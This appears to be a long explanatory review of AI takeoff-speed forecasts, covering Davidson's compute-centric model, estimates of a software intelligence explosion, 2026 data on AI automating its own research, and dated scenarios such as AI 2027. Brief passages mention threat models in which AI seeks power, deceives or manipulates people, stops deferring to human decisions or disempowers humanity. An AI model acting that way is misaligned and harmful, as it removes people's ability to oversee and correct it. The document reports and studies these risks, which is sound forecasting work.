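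Davidson concedes that the starting point of 20% is fairly arbitrary. If it were 5%, a single success such as self-driving cars might be enough to mark the start of takeoff, and if it were 50%, AI might already have transformed the world by then. World output was about $100 trillion a year at the time, and roughly half of it went to workers, so AI that can do 20% of tasks could add about a fifth of that half, or $10 trillion a year.

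*Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* describes the measure as a share of jobs, but counting jobs and counting tasks can give very different results. If every job consisted of five equally valuable tasks and AI could do one task in each job, it would have reached the 20% level measured by tasks without being able to replace any worker.

Davidson's takeoff ends roughly where Bostrom's begins. Davidson chose the earlier period because he thought disagreements about speed were mainly about how long AI would have huge effects before reaching human level.

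### The size of the gap

Davidson's best guess was that AGI would need 10,000 times as much effective compute to train as AI at the 20% level. He considered anything from 10 times to 100 million times plausible.

Some of his evidence came from language models. He estimated that OpenAI's GPT-3 took about 300 times as much effective compute to train as its predecessor, GPT-2. He guessed, based on what both models could do, that going from AI that can do 20% of tasks to AI that can do all of them would take about two more jumps of that size, which would multiply effective compute by 90,000, or about five factors of ten.

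He also used human brain size to estimate the gap. Studies suggested to him that a 10% larger brain might add about 4.5 IQ points. A tenfold increase equals about 24 successive increases of 10%, so it would add about 110 points, which he thought was enough to cross the gap. An AI model ten times as large needs about 100 times as much computation to train, because it also learns from ten times as much data, so this estimate puts the gap at only two factors of ten in training computation.

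The brain comparison treats intelligence as a single scale, which Davidson recognised as a serious weakness because AI can be far better than people at some tasks and useless at others. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, he notes that people may have automated more than 80% of the cognitive tasks of 1700, when most people worked in farming, using machines that came nowhere near doing the rest. If AI reaches 20% in a similar way, the gap could be very wide.

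On the other hand, firms may find it hard to automate only part of a job. Davidson imagines 100 basic tasks, of which each job needs 90. If firms couldn't use AI in a job until the AI could do 80 of those 90, AI would have little effect until it could do most of the basic tasks. Soon afterwards it would be able to do whole jobs, so the gap would be small.

None of this evidence measures the gap directly. The estimate of four orders of magnitude is a compromise between rough analogies. Among the inputs that are both important and uncertain, Davidson ranked the gap second, after the training requirement for AGI.

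### Growth from human investment

Davidson assumed that companies and governments would "wake up" to AI's potential when it could readily automate about 6% of tasks. Investment would then rise about as fast as practical limits allowed.

| Source of growth in the largest training run | Growth rate after the wake-up |
|---|---|
| Worldwide spending on AI computing | 22% a year |
| Share of the world's AI computing that goes to the largest run | About 75% a year, until it reaches a ceiling |
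| Operations per dollar | About 23% a year at first, rising slowly towards 88% |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 31% a year |

He called such figures "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data". To get the 22%, for example, he averaged the midpoints of three ranges, one each from the chipmaker TSMC's revenue growth, munitions production during the Second World War, and the time it takes to build a chip factory.

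The figures for hardware and algorithms come from a semi-endogenous growth model. In an endogenous growth model, technology improves because people do research, instead of improving at a rate that the economist sets from outside. The "semi" means that research has diminishing returns, so progress slows down unless research effort keeps growing. Davidson's version is

growth rate of technology = r × growth rate of cumulative research

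The parameter r is the number of times a technology doubles when the total amount of research ever done on it doubles. Davidson estimated r as 5.2 for hardware, using past data on graphics chips, and used 1.25 for algorithms. With these values, each doubling of operations per dollar takes about 14% more research than the one before, and each doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes about 74% more.

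Because cumulative research includes past work, new spending takes a long time to show results. Davidson expected the growth rate of annual spending on hardware research to rise from 5% to 17%. Cumulative research would then take about eight years to reach even 10% annual growth. It would take more than a decade to reach 17%, at which point operations per dollar would grow at 5.2 × 17%, or 88%, a year.

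Together, the four sources increase effective compute by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year while the largest training run takes a growing share of the world's computing, and by about 0.4 a year afterwards. At an average of 0.5 a year, a gap of four orders of magnitude takes eight years to cross.

### How AI speeds up its own development

This estimate of eight years leaves out any research that AI does itself. To include it, the *Takeoff speeds report* gives a simplified equation for the total input to software research:

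I = L^(1−f) × C^f

Here L is the number of human researchers, C is the effective compute that runs AI researchers, and f is the share of research tasks that AI does. When f is zero, only the number of people matters. When f is one, only the amount of computing matters. In between, the growth rate of research input is

g(I) = (1−f) × g(L) + f × g(C)

If effective compute grows at 100% a year, AI that does a quarter of the tasks adds 25 percentage points to the growth of research input, about as much as Davidson expected from rising human investment. In hardware research, AI also matches the contribution of rising human investment when it does about 25% of the tasks. For spending on chips, the share is about 45%, because that spending depends on growth in the whole economy, where he assumed that buildings and machines account for half of production.

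More effective compute creates two feedback loops. It allows larger training runs, which produce AI that can do more kinds of research task, and it lets developers run more copies of AI on the tasks it can already do. Both lead to better chips and algorithms, which increase effective compute again.

The simplified equation exaggerates the benefit, because abundant AI labour on one task can't fully make up for scarce human labour on another. A million AI programmers achieve little if one overworked engineer has to approve every change. The full simulation therefore limits the gain. If AI automates a share x of the tasks, output rises by at least

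1 / (1−x)

because people can concentrate on what remains. With unlimited AI labour and Davidson's best guess about bottlenecks, it rises by at most

1 / (1−x)^3

Automating half of the tasks therefore multiplies output by between two and eight. Automating a fifth multiplies it by between 1.25 and about two, so AI at that level is useful to researchers but doesn't transform their work.

### A gap of four factors of ten

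To see how much this feedback can shorten a takeoff, suppose the gap is a factor of 10,000 and effective compute grows at a continuously compounded rate of 115% a year, or about tenfold every two years. If that rate stayed constant, the takeoff would last about eight years.

Now suppose AI's help with research doubles the speed after each factor of ten. These numbers are for easy arithmetic and do not come from the simulation.

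| Part of the gap | Factors of ten per year | Time needed | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| First factor of ten | 0.5 | 2 years | 2 years |
| Second | 1 | 1 year | 3 years |
| Third | 2 | 6 months | 3 years 6 months |
| Fourth | 4 | 3 months | 3 years 9 months |

The takeoff now lasts less than half as long. After three years, AI has crossed half of the gap, but 80% of the takeoff is over. A government that waited until then to respond would have nine months left.

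In the full simulation with Davidson's best-guess values, takeoff took about twelve years without AI automation and about five years with it. The figure without automation was longer than eight years because the simulation includes further delays to human investment.

### Three years, with a wide spread

To allow for uncertainty, Davidson ran the simulation 10,000 times with different values. He rejected combinations implying that AI in 2023 could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of research and development. This reduced the median gap to 3.3 factors of ten. He also allowed that AI research might be easier to automate than other work. Together these changes lowered the median from five years to about three.

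The table gives the length of takeoff in years, assuming that AGI arrives before 2100.

| Percentile | Tasks in the whole economy | Tasks in hardware and software research | Whole economy, if AGI takes far less compute | Davidson's own estimate for the whole economy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 20th | 1.2 | 2.2 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 50th | 2.9 | 4.3 | 1.7 | 3 |
| 80th | 7.6 | 9.6 | 3.9 | 10 |
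| 90th | 12.5 | 14.6 | 6.1 | 20 |

In the main version, 70% of the probability falls between about ten months and seven and a half years, so most of it is within or close to the intermediate speed. Lowering the median training requirement from about 10^36 operations to 10^31 makes takeoff faster, partly because it leaves less room for a wide gap.

Takeoff looks slower when Davidson counts only research tasks. AI may be able to automate 20% of research well before it can automate 20% of the economy, so the measured takeoff starts earlier.

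His own estimate has a wider spread than the simulation's results. He gave about a 6% chance that AI would make a jump, somewhere around human ability, equal to more than ten years of earlier progress. The simulation can't represent such a jump. He also thought that ordinary delays, such as gathering training data and moving researchers to new work, would make most takeoffs about 30% longer.

Davidson expected superintelligence to arrive less than a year after AGI unless people deliberately slowed down. AGI could increase the labour available for software research more than tenfold, and algorithms were already doubling in efficiency roughly every year. His estimate depends partly on how far software can improve without new chips. He acknowledged that slow experiments or training runs lasting several months could hold back progress, but still thought a year would be enough.

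On his central estimates, going from AI that could do a fifth of cognitive work to superintelligence would take about four years, with most of that time coming before AGI.

### What AI could do and what firms use it for

Davidson's measure covers the tasks AI could do within a year of serious effort by firms, and actual use might lag far behind. He thought AI would probably take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of tasks to being able to do all of them. He expected actual use to take about ten years to spread from 20% of tasks to more than 95%, if AI reliably did what people wanted. Besides the usual slow spread of new technology, he expected workers and firms to resist being replaced and people to be wary of letting AI make important decisions.

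The simulation includes no such delays, so the economic growth it forecasts is too fast. In the median results, world output is doubling every 8.4 years when full automation is five years away, every 2.4 years when it is two years away, and every 0.7 years when it is one year away. Davidson said that these growth rates were probably too high.

Slow adoption could also slow the takeoff itself, because AI speeds up research only if researchers use it. Davidson expected shorter delays in AI laboratories, which don't need to win over customers or wait for as many regulators. Anthropic's self-reported figures for 2026 support this expectation.

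The delay matters more for anyone hoping for a warning from the economy. Davidson gave a 15% chance that AI would become able to disempower humanity before it added $3 trillion a year to world output, not counting its contribution to AI research. Kokotajlo worried about this kind of case. If AI did not share people's aims, its effects could also grow suddenly, because it might stop waiting for people to decide where to use it.

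The model doesn't estimate when AI might become good at deceiving or manipulating people. Davidson thought AI would probably need to be able to do more than 70% of cognitive tasks before it could threaten humanity's survival by seeking power. If a much narrower set of skills would be enough, the model is a poor guide to how much time people have to act.

### Equipment, data and spare chips

Even unlimited AI labour needs laboratories, factories and machines. Davidson's "wild guess" was that unlimited AGIs with no additional equipment could raise world output about sixfold and speed up hardware research about a hundredfold. The economic results depend heavily on these two guesses.

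He did not model training data. Takeoff could take longer than the simulation implies if good data is slow to produce, or less time if AI makes data easy to produce.

Spare chips could make takeoff much faster. Suppose the gap is only a factor of 100 in computation and the largest training run uses a small fraction of the world's AI chips. A company could buy most of a year's chip production, train a model with 100 times as much computation, and cross the whole gap without better chips or algorithms. Altman meant this danger when he talked about compute overhang. Davidson noted that developers could remove the overhang by using more of the world's chips before AI became very capable, but that this might also bring AGI forward by many years.

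Trent Kannegieter's critical review of Davidson's report gave five independent arguments for longer median timelines. But a later date for AGI would not necessarily mean a longer takeoff. In Davidson's model, if the training requirement for AGI stays fixed, a narrower gap delays AGI and shortens the takeoff, because AI becomes useful for research only near the end. Christiano had already argued that slower takeoffs bring large effects sooner, and Davidson's model lets a user calculate how much sooner.

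### The original dates and later data

In 2023, the simulation gave 2043 as the median year for full automation of cognitive tasks. That was ten years earlier than Cotra's method gave for AGI with nearly the same training requirements. Davidson attributed most of the difference to AI helping with research before AGI and to faster growth in spending. One run in ten reached full automation by the middle of 2029. With the lower training requirement, the median was 2033.

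Better data on algorithms would bring these dates forward. To estimate r, Davidson started from OpenAI's finding that the computation needed for a standard image-recognition test had halved every 16 months, so efficiency grew by 52% a year. Research spending had grown by about 20% a year, which made r about 2.5. He halved this to 1.25 because he expected progress towards AGI to be slower than progress on a well-defined test.

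A later analysis by Epoch AI put the halving time for image recognition at ten months, or growth of about 83% a year. The same calculation gives an r of about 4.2, or 2.1 after halving. Davidson reported that an r of 2.5 would bring AGI forward by about three years and speed up takeoff, so a value of 2.1 should have a somewhat smaller effect. However, the training requirement influences the result more than r does.

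Investment is another weak point in Davidson's model, because he chose in advance when spending would start to rise and how quickly. He called these assumptions "hacky". Epoch AI's 2025 GATE model also uses effective compute, gradual automation of tasks, and semi-endogenous growth, but its investment depends on the returns that AI is expected to bring, and expanding quickly is costly. GATE can therefore show how the prospect of automation affects spending before the automation happens.

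A reader of *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* called Davidson's simulation "still (unfortunately) the world's best model of AGI takeoff". That reservation seems fair, because even though GATE treats investment more carefully, its users still have to guess how much effective compute full automation would take.

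## The software feedback loop and how long it could run

Davidson's guess that superintelligence would follow AGI within about a year depended partly on how far software could improve without new chips. He and Daniel Eth examined this in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI.

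Eth and Davidson imagined that AI has just become able to do every task in AI research, and that the supply of chips stops growing at that moment. Progress can then come only from better software, which includes model designs, training methods, data, and "scaffolding", the programs around a model that let it use tools or work in several steps. If progress still kept accelerating, that would be a software intelligence explosion.

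Eth and Davidson assumed a fixed amount of hardware to see whether software progress alone could sustain the acceleration. In reality, companies would keep buying chips, which would make an intelligence explosion more likely. Many proposals for regulating AI rely on tracking chips, and they would need additional measures to cover progress that requires no new chips.

### Why acceleration depends on r

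Eth and Davidson explain the loop with imaginary AIs that write research papers. At first the hardware can run one AI, which writes one paper a month. Two papers make the software twice as efficient, so after two months the same hardware runs two AIs.

Suppose the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18. Two AIs need three months to write six papers, and four AIs need four and a half months to write 18. Progress slows even though the number of AIs keeps doubling.

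Now suppose each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last. The first takes two months, the second a month and a half, and the third about five weeks. If this continued forever, infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months. Research gets harder in both cases, but here the workforce grows faster than the difficulty.

Davidson's parameter r, the number of doublings of software per doubling of cumulative research, measures how quickly the difficulty grows. The effect on speed follows in a few steps:

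1. For software to double once, cumulative research has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r).
2. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before.
3. AI does all the research on fixed hardware, so each doubling of software also doubles the research done per month.
4. The time for each doubling, compared with the one before, is therefore

2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

If r is 1, every doubling takes the same amount of time and growth is exponential. Each doubling takes less time than the last if r is above 1, and more time if r is below 1.

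Suppose the first doubling takes four months. The table shows how long software would take to double ten times, which makes it about a thousand times as good.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 2.1 | 0.7 times | 1 month | 5 days | 13 months |
| 1.25 | 0.87 times | 2.3 months | 5 weeks | 23 months |
| 1 | The same | 4 months | 4 months | 3 years 4 months |
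| About 0.8 | 1.2 times | 8 months | 21 months | 8.7 years |

Here, a fairly wide range of r gives a takeoff of one to several years, whereas Yudkowsky's keyhole argument was that only a narrow range of conditions would produce a takeoff on human timescales. Davidson used the value of 1.25 for algorithms in 2023.

The durations also depend on the length of the first doubling. If it took one month instead of four, every duration in the table would be a quarter as long, and the thirteen months would become a little over three.

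Eth and Davidson estimated that the efficiency of AI software had recently been doubling about every six months. They expected AI systems doing the research to shorten this to perhaps a month or two, because a company that can train a leading model can also run many copies of it. They put the number at probably hundreds of thousands in 2025 and many millions within a few years. But the first AI able to do all the research might need thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of expert thought, in which case ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people.

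Even a loop that is slowing down could be disruptive for a while. If r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes one month, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software would improve about thirtyfold in a little under a year before progress became much slower. Eth and Davidson thought this was roughly comparable to a year of combined progress from software, hardware and higher spending at the pace of the time, but it would start from AI that could already do all AI research.

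### Estimating r from past research

Eth and Davidson estimated r from past growth in software and research, as Davidson had in 2023. This time they relied mainly on estimates by Epoch AI, which approximated research effort by the number of researchers in a field.

| Type of software | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| AI that learns by trial and error (use of training data) | 1.6 |
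| Programs that solve logic puzzles | 3.5 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan within limits) | 1.1 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |

They considered image recognition the most relevant to advanced AI. The estimate of r for image recognition is uncertain, ranging from 0.8 to 2.4, and it concerns the cost of training a system rather than running one. Preliminary work at Epoch AI suggested that r for language models was at least as high.

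They also made a rough estimate for algorithms of all kinds. The typical algorithm for large problems had become 28% more efficient each year, while the number of programmers and computer science graduates in the United States had grown by about 7% a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of about 4, though they advised readers to be especially skeptical of this figure.

Eth and Davidson then adjusted the estimates. Counting the gains from better scaffolding and faster-running models, in addition to those from training, might raise r by up to a factor of two. Counting new abilities, which measures of efficiency partly miss, might raise it by another factor of two. This gave them a range of about 1 to 4, which they lowered to between 0.5 and 2 because past researchers had a growing supply of computing power, and researchers limited to fixed hardware would not.

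These adjustments are judgements, and they affect the estimate more than the data do. The final range for r includes values above and below 1. If the first doubling takes a month, ten doublings take a little over three months when r is 2 and about 85 years when r is 0.5. The evidence supports taking a software explosion seriously, but it gives very little indication of how long one would last.

r cannot stay above 1 for ever either, because there is a limit to what a fixed set of chips can do. Eth and Davidson saw no reason to think that this limit lies just above human ability. People vary widely in ability, and they still gain from larger populations and specialisation. Developers will also probably train such AI with far more computation than a person's brain performs while growing up, which suggests that training could become much more efficient.

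### Years of progress in one year

In the later paper *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) gave about a 60% chance that software improvements would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year. They put the chance of compressing more than ten years into less than one at about 20%. A "year of progress" here means what the field had recently achieved in a year from better software and more computing power combined.

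That leaves about 40% for between three and ten years of progress, and another 40% for less than three. If ten years of progress separate human-level AI from superintelligence, software improvements alone would have only about a 20% chance of closing the gap within a year.

The calculation depends on three quantities: how much faster software improves once AI takes over the research, the value of r, and how far software can improve. Davidson and Houlden ran the model many times with different values for each. In the model, r falls and progress slows as software approaches its limits.

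They knew least about the limits, which they estimated by asking various people how AI could become more efficient than the human brain, and by how much. After readers objected on LessWrong, a co-author agreed that the true uncertainty was "way bigger" than the range in the model, and that a wider range would put more probability on very dramatic explosions. The 20% may therefore be too low, at least if the estimates of r and the initial speed are sound.

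### Whether experiments need more chips

The main objection to a software explosion is that AI research needs experiments as well as ideas, and experiments need computing power. If a million AI researchers share the chips that a thousand people used before, each has a thousandth of the computing power that each person had, so they may have far more ideas than they can test.

Experiments already take up most of companies' research computing power. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used 10% of its research computing in 2024 to train the final versions of released models and the rest for experiments and other training.

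Eth and Davidson replied that better algorithms also reduce the computing power that experiments need. If researchers learn to train a model as good as GPT-3 on a laptop, anyone with a laptop can run experiments at that scale. Researchers can also learn from small experiments, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. AI systems doing the research could plan each experiment more carefully, stop it as soon as the result was clear, and concentrate on work that needs less computation, such as scaffolding.

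Later evidence weakens the argument about small experiments. Gundlach and colleagues, whose work Cunningham and colleagues discuss, found that algorithmic progress had been about 2.5-fold a year for large models and 1.5-fold for small ones. If an improvement helps only large models, researchers can't discover its value by testing it on small ones. Some better algorithms might also be useless until a company has enough chips to train with them.

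But developers may have found algorithms suited to large models because they expected to keep building larger ones. If they had been stuck with the same chips, they might have looked for and found different improvements. The historical record can't settle this, because researchers have never had to work for long with a fixed supply of computing power.

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, two of Cunningham's co-authors, used changes in the relative prices of research labour and experiments to estimate how well one can replace the other, but their results were inconclusive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and compare what they achieve. Asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both would be cheaper.

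Training time is a separate obstacle, because the most powerful models take months to train. Software could hardly double every five days if each doubling required a new model. Eth and Davidson answered that developers could use part of each gain to shorten training. If training became 30 times as efficient, for example, a company could train a model with ten times as much effective compute in a third of the time. They concluded that training time would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent it. A delay of several months would still matter a great deal in a takeoff that otherwise lasted a year.

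Tom Reed makes a different objection in *Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence* (2026). He argues that AI needs a supply of problems to become good at solving them, and that these come only from slow, expensive work in the real world. On this view, AI inside a data centre might become superb at AI research without becoming superhuman at medicine or diplomacy. The objection seems strongest for skills that are hard to practise in simulation. Even if it is right, AI could still become dangerous in fields such as hacking, where computers can check the results.

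The feedback loop could also run through hardware. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, distinguish between better software, better chip technology and the production of more chips. They argue in *Three types of intelligence explosion* that the loops involving hardware might start more gradually but could eventually become very fast, even if software progress had already levelled off. Robots could extend the same process to factories, mines and power stations, in what some writers call an "industrial explosion". This growth would involve many countries and industries, while a software explosion would be more likely to concentrate power in one company or country.

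### The strength of the loop in 2026

By 2026, AI was doing enough research for economists to try to measure the feedback loop. Cunningham and colleagues asked whether AI progress would keep speeding up if companies stopped adding staff and computing power. They call this a "self-sustaining acceleration". Unlike Eth and Davidson, they did not assume that AI already does all the research.

Their calculation starts from the return to research, which is the same quantity as r. They assumed that algorithmic efficiency and research effort, including experiments, both triple each year, so the return is about 1, the dividing line. At that value, progress sustains itself only if each doubling of algorithmic efficiency also doubles research effort.

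They measured a model's capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that Epoch AI calculates from many different tests. In past data, doubling a model's effective compute raised its score by about 4.5 points. Research effort would have to double over those 4.5 points, or rise by about 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would need to become about 15% more productive at research by switching to it.

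The actual gain appears to be smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released alongside its first coding agent in February 2025. Studies from that time found no clear benefit from AI in engineering work. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. To meet the threshold, productivity would have had to rise roughly tenfold.

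Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high. It also covers only the work people do, and research depends on computing power too. Technical workers in a wider survey by METR, an organisation that tests AI capabilities, reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. A twofold gain would be only about 4% a point.

But their conclusion depends on an uncertain growth rate. They list one estimate in which AI software as a whole becomes ten times as efficient each year, instead of three times. At that rate, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7% a point. A fourfold gain in productivity would exceed that threshold, but a twofold gain would not. The loop is also probably getting stronger as models improve, and an average over 16 points can hide a recent increase.

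METR's *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (July 2026), a note by two of the paper's authors, calls the calibration "very loose" and cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The calculation is most useful for showing which measurements would change the answer.

Companies' own figures show AI doing much more research, but they don't measure how much research has sped up. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the code each engineer added per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. When Anthropic compared decisions about what to do next in a research project, Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time, compared with 50% for Claude models from 2025.

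OpenAI's researchers also rely on AI much more heavily than they did. An OpenAI chart reproduced by Willison (2026) shows the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rising from almost nothing in February to about $150 in June and $600 in late August. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, guessed that the last jump came when staff gained access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra. At $150 an hour, $600 would buy four hours of human work, but spending on AI doesn't measure how much people get from using it.

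Anthropic's index of AI's share of its research had reached 26% by August, but the company found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress. These findings are compatible because, in Davidson's model, automating 26% of tasks multiplies output by between 1.35 and about 2.5, and a doubling would be in the upper half of that range.

AI may also be taking on the easiest improvements. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI research agent to a robot that helps pick apples but can reach only the low-hanging ones. The robot speeds up the harvest until those apples are gone.

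METR tested AI agents on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that 82 improvements had already made training 33 times as fast. METR estimated that each further 1% improvement took people about 16 hours of work, costing roughly $2,500, though it considered the figure very uncertain. Six AI models then tried to improve on the record from March 2026, with up to $10,000 to spend, enough to pay people for about a 4% improvement, but made only small contributions. The contest is a hard test because people had already found so many improvements, but a long software explosion would also depend on finding gains after the easy ones were gone.

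AI's uneven abilities could produce a short burst of progress. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training a model, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process a thousand times cheaper would cut the total cost by only about half. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes "growth spurts". They also think AI progress may speed up in fields where computers can check the answers, such as programming and mathematics, well before it does in the rest of the economy.

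The speed of progress is an unreliable sign of whether the loop sustains itself. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the loop with a reproduction number, like those used for diseases, that compares the strength of AI's feedback with the rate at which research becomes harder. Progress can be fast without a self-sustaining loop if human researchers are very productive or companies spend heavily. The loop can also become self-sustaining before anyone sees progress accelerate, just as an outbreak starts with a few cases.

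Outsiders would therefore need to measure the feedback directly. Cunningham and colleagues asked companies to publish how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI models. They found no public data on spending to run the models, which pays for the AI systems that do research.

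## Scenarios dated month by month

Models of the software feedback loop estimate how long takeoff will last, but they don't describe what companies and governments do in the meantime. Kokotajlo (2021), in *What 2026 looks like (Daniel's median future)*, instead wrote the future as a history with dates. He described 2022 as realistically as he could, assumed those events had happened, described 2023, and continued up to 2026. He hoped that writing forwards would keep him from choosing an ending and arranging the story to reach it, as most authors do.

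He complained that even Christiano's failure stories gave no dates, durations or numbers. He also quoted Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, who wanted someone to write a trajectory giving world GDP for every year until an intelligence explosion. Shlegeris said he couldn't write a plausible one himself "for anything except a ridiculously fast takeoff". This is good evidence that in 2021 takeoffs lasting months to years still lacked detailed scenarios, although there were already names and equations for them.

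Kokotajlo's post did not supply one either, because it stops before AGI. He drafted an instalment for 2027 in which AI takes over, but didn't publish it. The predictions he did publish have a good reputation, and *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026) called them "frighteningly accurate". But they cover years in which people still did nearly all AI research, so their accuracy is weak evidence that the method works for takeoff.

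One reader suspected that the format affects the dates. Two writers might tell much the same story, but if one wrote an instalment for each year and the other wrote one for every two years, the second story would take twice as long.

### A decade of research in a year

The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner covered takeoff in *From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of his 2024 series *Situational Awareness*. He expected the step from fully automated AI research to vastly superhuman AI to take about a year, but thought it might take only a few months, or at most a few years.

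His estimate starts with algorithmic progress of half an order of magnitude, or about a factor of three, per year. At that pace, algorithms become 100,000 times as efficient in ten years. He calculated that by 2027 a leading company could run AIs equivalent to about 100 million human researchers, compared with a few hundred people at the time. He assumed that this would make research ten times as fast, rather than a million times, because the AIs would have to share a limited supply of computing power for experiments. A decade of progress would then take a year.

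The result depends on that factor of ten. Aschenbrenner defended it by pointing out that some human researchers make ten times as much progress as others with the same computing power. This shows that skill matters a great deal, but not how much it could improve beyond that of the best people.

He also gave a slower schedule, in case the last parts of a researcher's job were hard to automate:

| Period | What AI can do | Speed of progress |
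|---|---|---|
| 2026–27 | Most of an engineer's work, with blind spots elsewhere | 1.5 to 2 times as fast |
| 2027–28 | More than 90% of AI research | At least 3 times as fast |
| 2028–29 | All AI research, leading to superintelligence | At least 10 times as fast |

On this schedule takeoff lasts about two years from the first noticeable acceleration, but only about a year from full automation.

Aschenbrenner added that companies might do only one or two big training runs during that year, because each run takes months. Each new model would then include several orders of magnitude of improvement at once, so models could improve in large jumps even if the research behind them progressed smoothly.

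### AI 2027's milestones

Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and Scott Alexander published *AI 2027*, the most detailed of these scenarios, in April 2025. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, from mid-2025. By 2027, a Chinese competitor is a few months behind OpenBrain.

Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) explain in *Takeoff Forecast* how they estimated the length of the takeoff. Like Eth and Davidson, they assume that the supply of computing power stays fixed. They also assume that a superhuman coder exists in March 2027. They define a superhuman coder as an AI that codes as well as the company's best engineer but finishes tasks 30 times as fast, and the company must be able to run 30 copies of it for every human researcher using 5% of its computing power.

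A superhuman AI researcher meets the same standard for all of AI research, including choosing experiments. A superintelligent AI researcher is twice as far above the company's best researcher as that person is above the median one. A superintelligence has roughly this advantage in every cognitive task.

| Milestone | Date in the story | Median date in the forecast | Research speed multiplier | Time humans alone would need to reach the next milestone | Median time with AI |
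|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 | March 2027 (assumed) | 5 | 4 years, with a 15% chance of none | 0.3 years |
| Superhuman AI researcher | August 2027 | July 2027 | 25 | 19 years | 0.3 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 | November 2027 | 250 | 95 years | 0.16 years |
| Superintelligence | December 2027 | April 2028 | 2,000 | – | – |

The last column adds up to about nine months, but the median for the whole takeoff is about a year. Each step could take far longer than its median but can't take less than zero time, so the possible delays are larger than the possible savings.

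Measuring instead from when AI passes human level gives a takeoff closer to half a year. *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander's announcement of the project on Astral Codex Ten, has AI pass that level in mid-2027 and become superintelligent by early 2028.

The takeoff forecast influenced the spacing of the story's milestones but did not directly set their dates. Lifland told the podcast host Daniel Filan, in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, that the team finished the forecast fairly late, when moving the story by a year or halving its speed would have meant a lot of rewriting. The forecast otherwise served mainly to explain the team's reasoning.

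### Four years of work in five months

The calculation for each gap uses the time the company's human researchers would need to cross the gap without AI help, and the research speed multiplier, which rises as the AI improves.

People would need four years to get from the superhuman coder to the superhuman AI researcher. AI makes research five times as fast at the start of this step and 25 times as fast at the end. The step would therefore take between about two months, the time needed at a constant 25 times, and almost ten months, the time needed at a constant five times.

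Suppose the multiplier grows by the same percentage with each year's worth of research completed:

| Human research completed | Multiplier | Calendar time |
|---|---|---|
| First year | 5 to 7.5 | 60 days |
| Second year | 7.5 to 11 | 40 days |
| Third year | 11 to 17 | 27 days |
| Fourth year | 17 to 25 | 18 days |
| Total | | 145 days |

In general, if people need Y years and the multiplier rises from a to b, the time is

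Y × (1/a − 1/b) / ln(b/a)

The formula gives 0.4 years, or just under five months, for the first gap. The 15% chance that the first superhuman coder is already a superhuman researcher lowers the median to about four months, consistent with the 0.3 years that Kokotajlo and Lifland report. The formula also reproduces their figures for the other two gaps.

This division works only if the people in the comparison start with the same technology as the AI. Research gets harder as the easy discoveries run out, so an AI that would have made research ten times as fast in 2025 won't necessarily make ten times as much progress per year when it arrives. Lifland told Filan that the takeoff forecast avoids this mistake because it is based on how long people would take from each milestone onwards. The team's separate forecast of when the superhuman coder would arrive did contain the mistake.

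### How firm the inputs are

Kokotajlo and Lifland had little data for either input. They arrived at the multiplier of five by listing ways unlimited coding labour would help a company that still had to wait for its experiments. The company could give all its computing power to the most promising team for a while, run smaller experiments, catch errors before they wasted computing time, and test more things at once. Multiplying their guesses for these effects gave 5.8, which they rounded down to five.

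For the superhuman AI researcher, the same method gave a speedup of 417. They thought this was too high and relied on two other estimates, 26 and 24. The estimate of 26 starts with researchers who work 30 times as fast. Because they have a thirtieth of the computing power for each hour of thought, progress is only about seven times as fast. They then multiplied by three for having more researchers and by 2.5 for raising everyone to the level of the best, and roughly halved the result because copies of one AI share the same blind spots.

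Several of these figures come from very small surveys. Eight current or former researchers and engineers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind estimated how much a company would gain if all its staff were as good as its best people, and five people answered another survey, about faster AI workers. The authors also accepted a method when it gave six and rejected it when it gave 417, which is a little worrying, though they acknowledge the problem.

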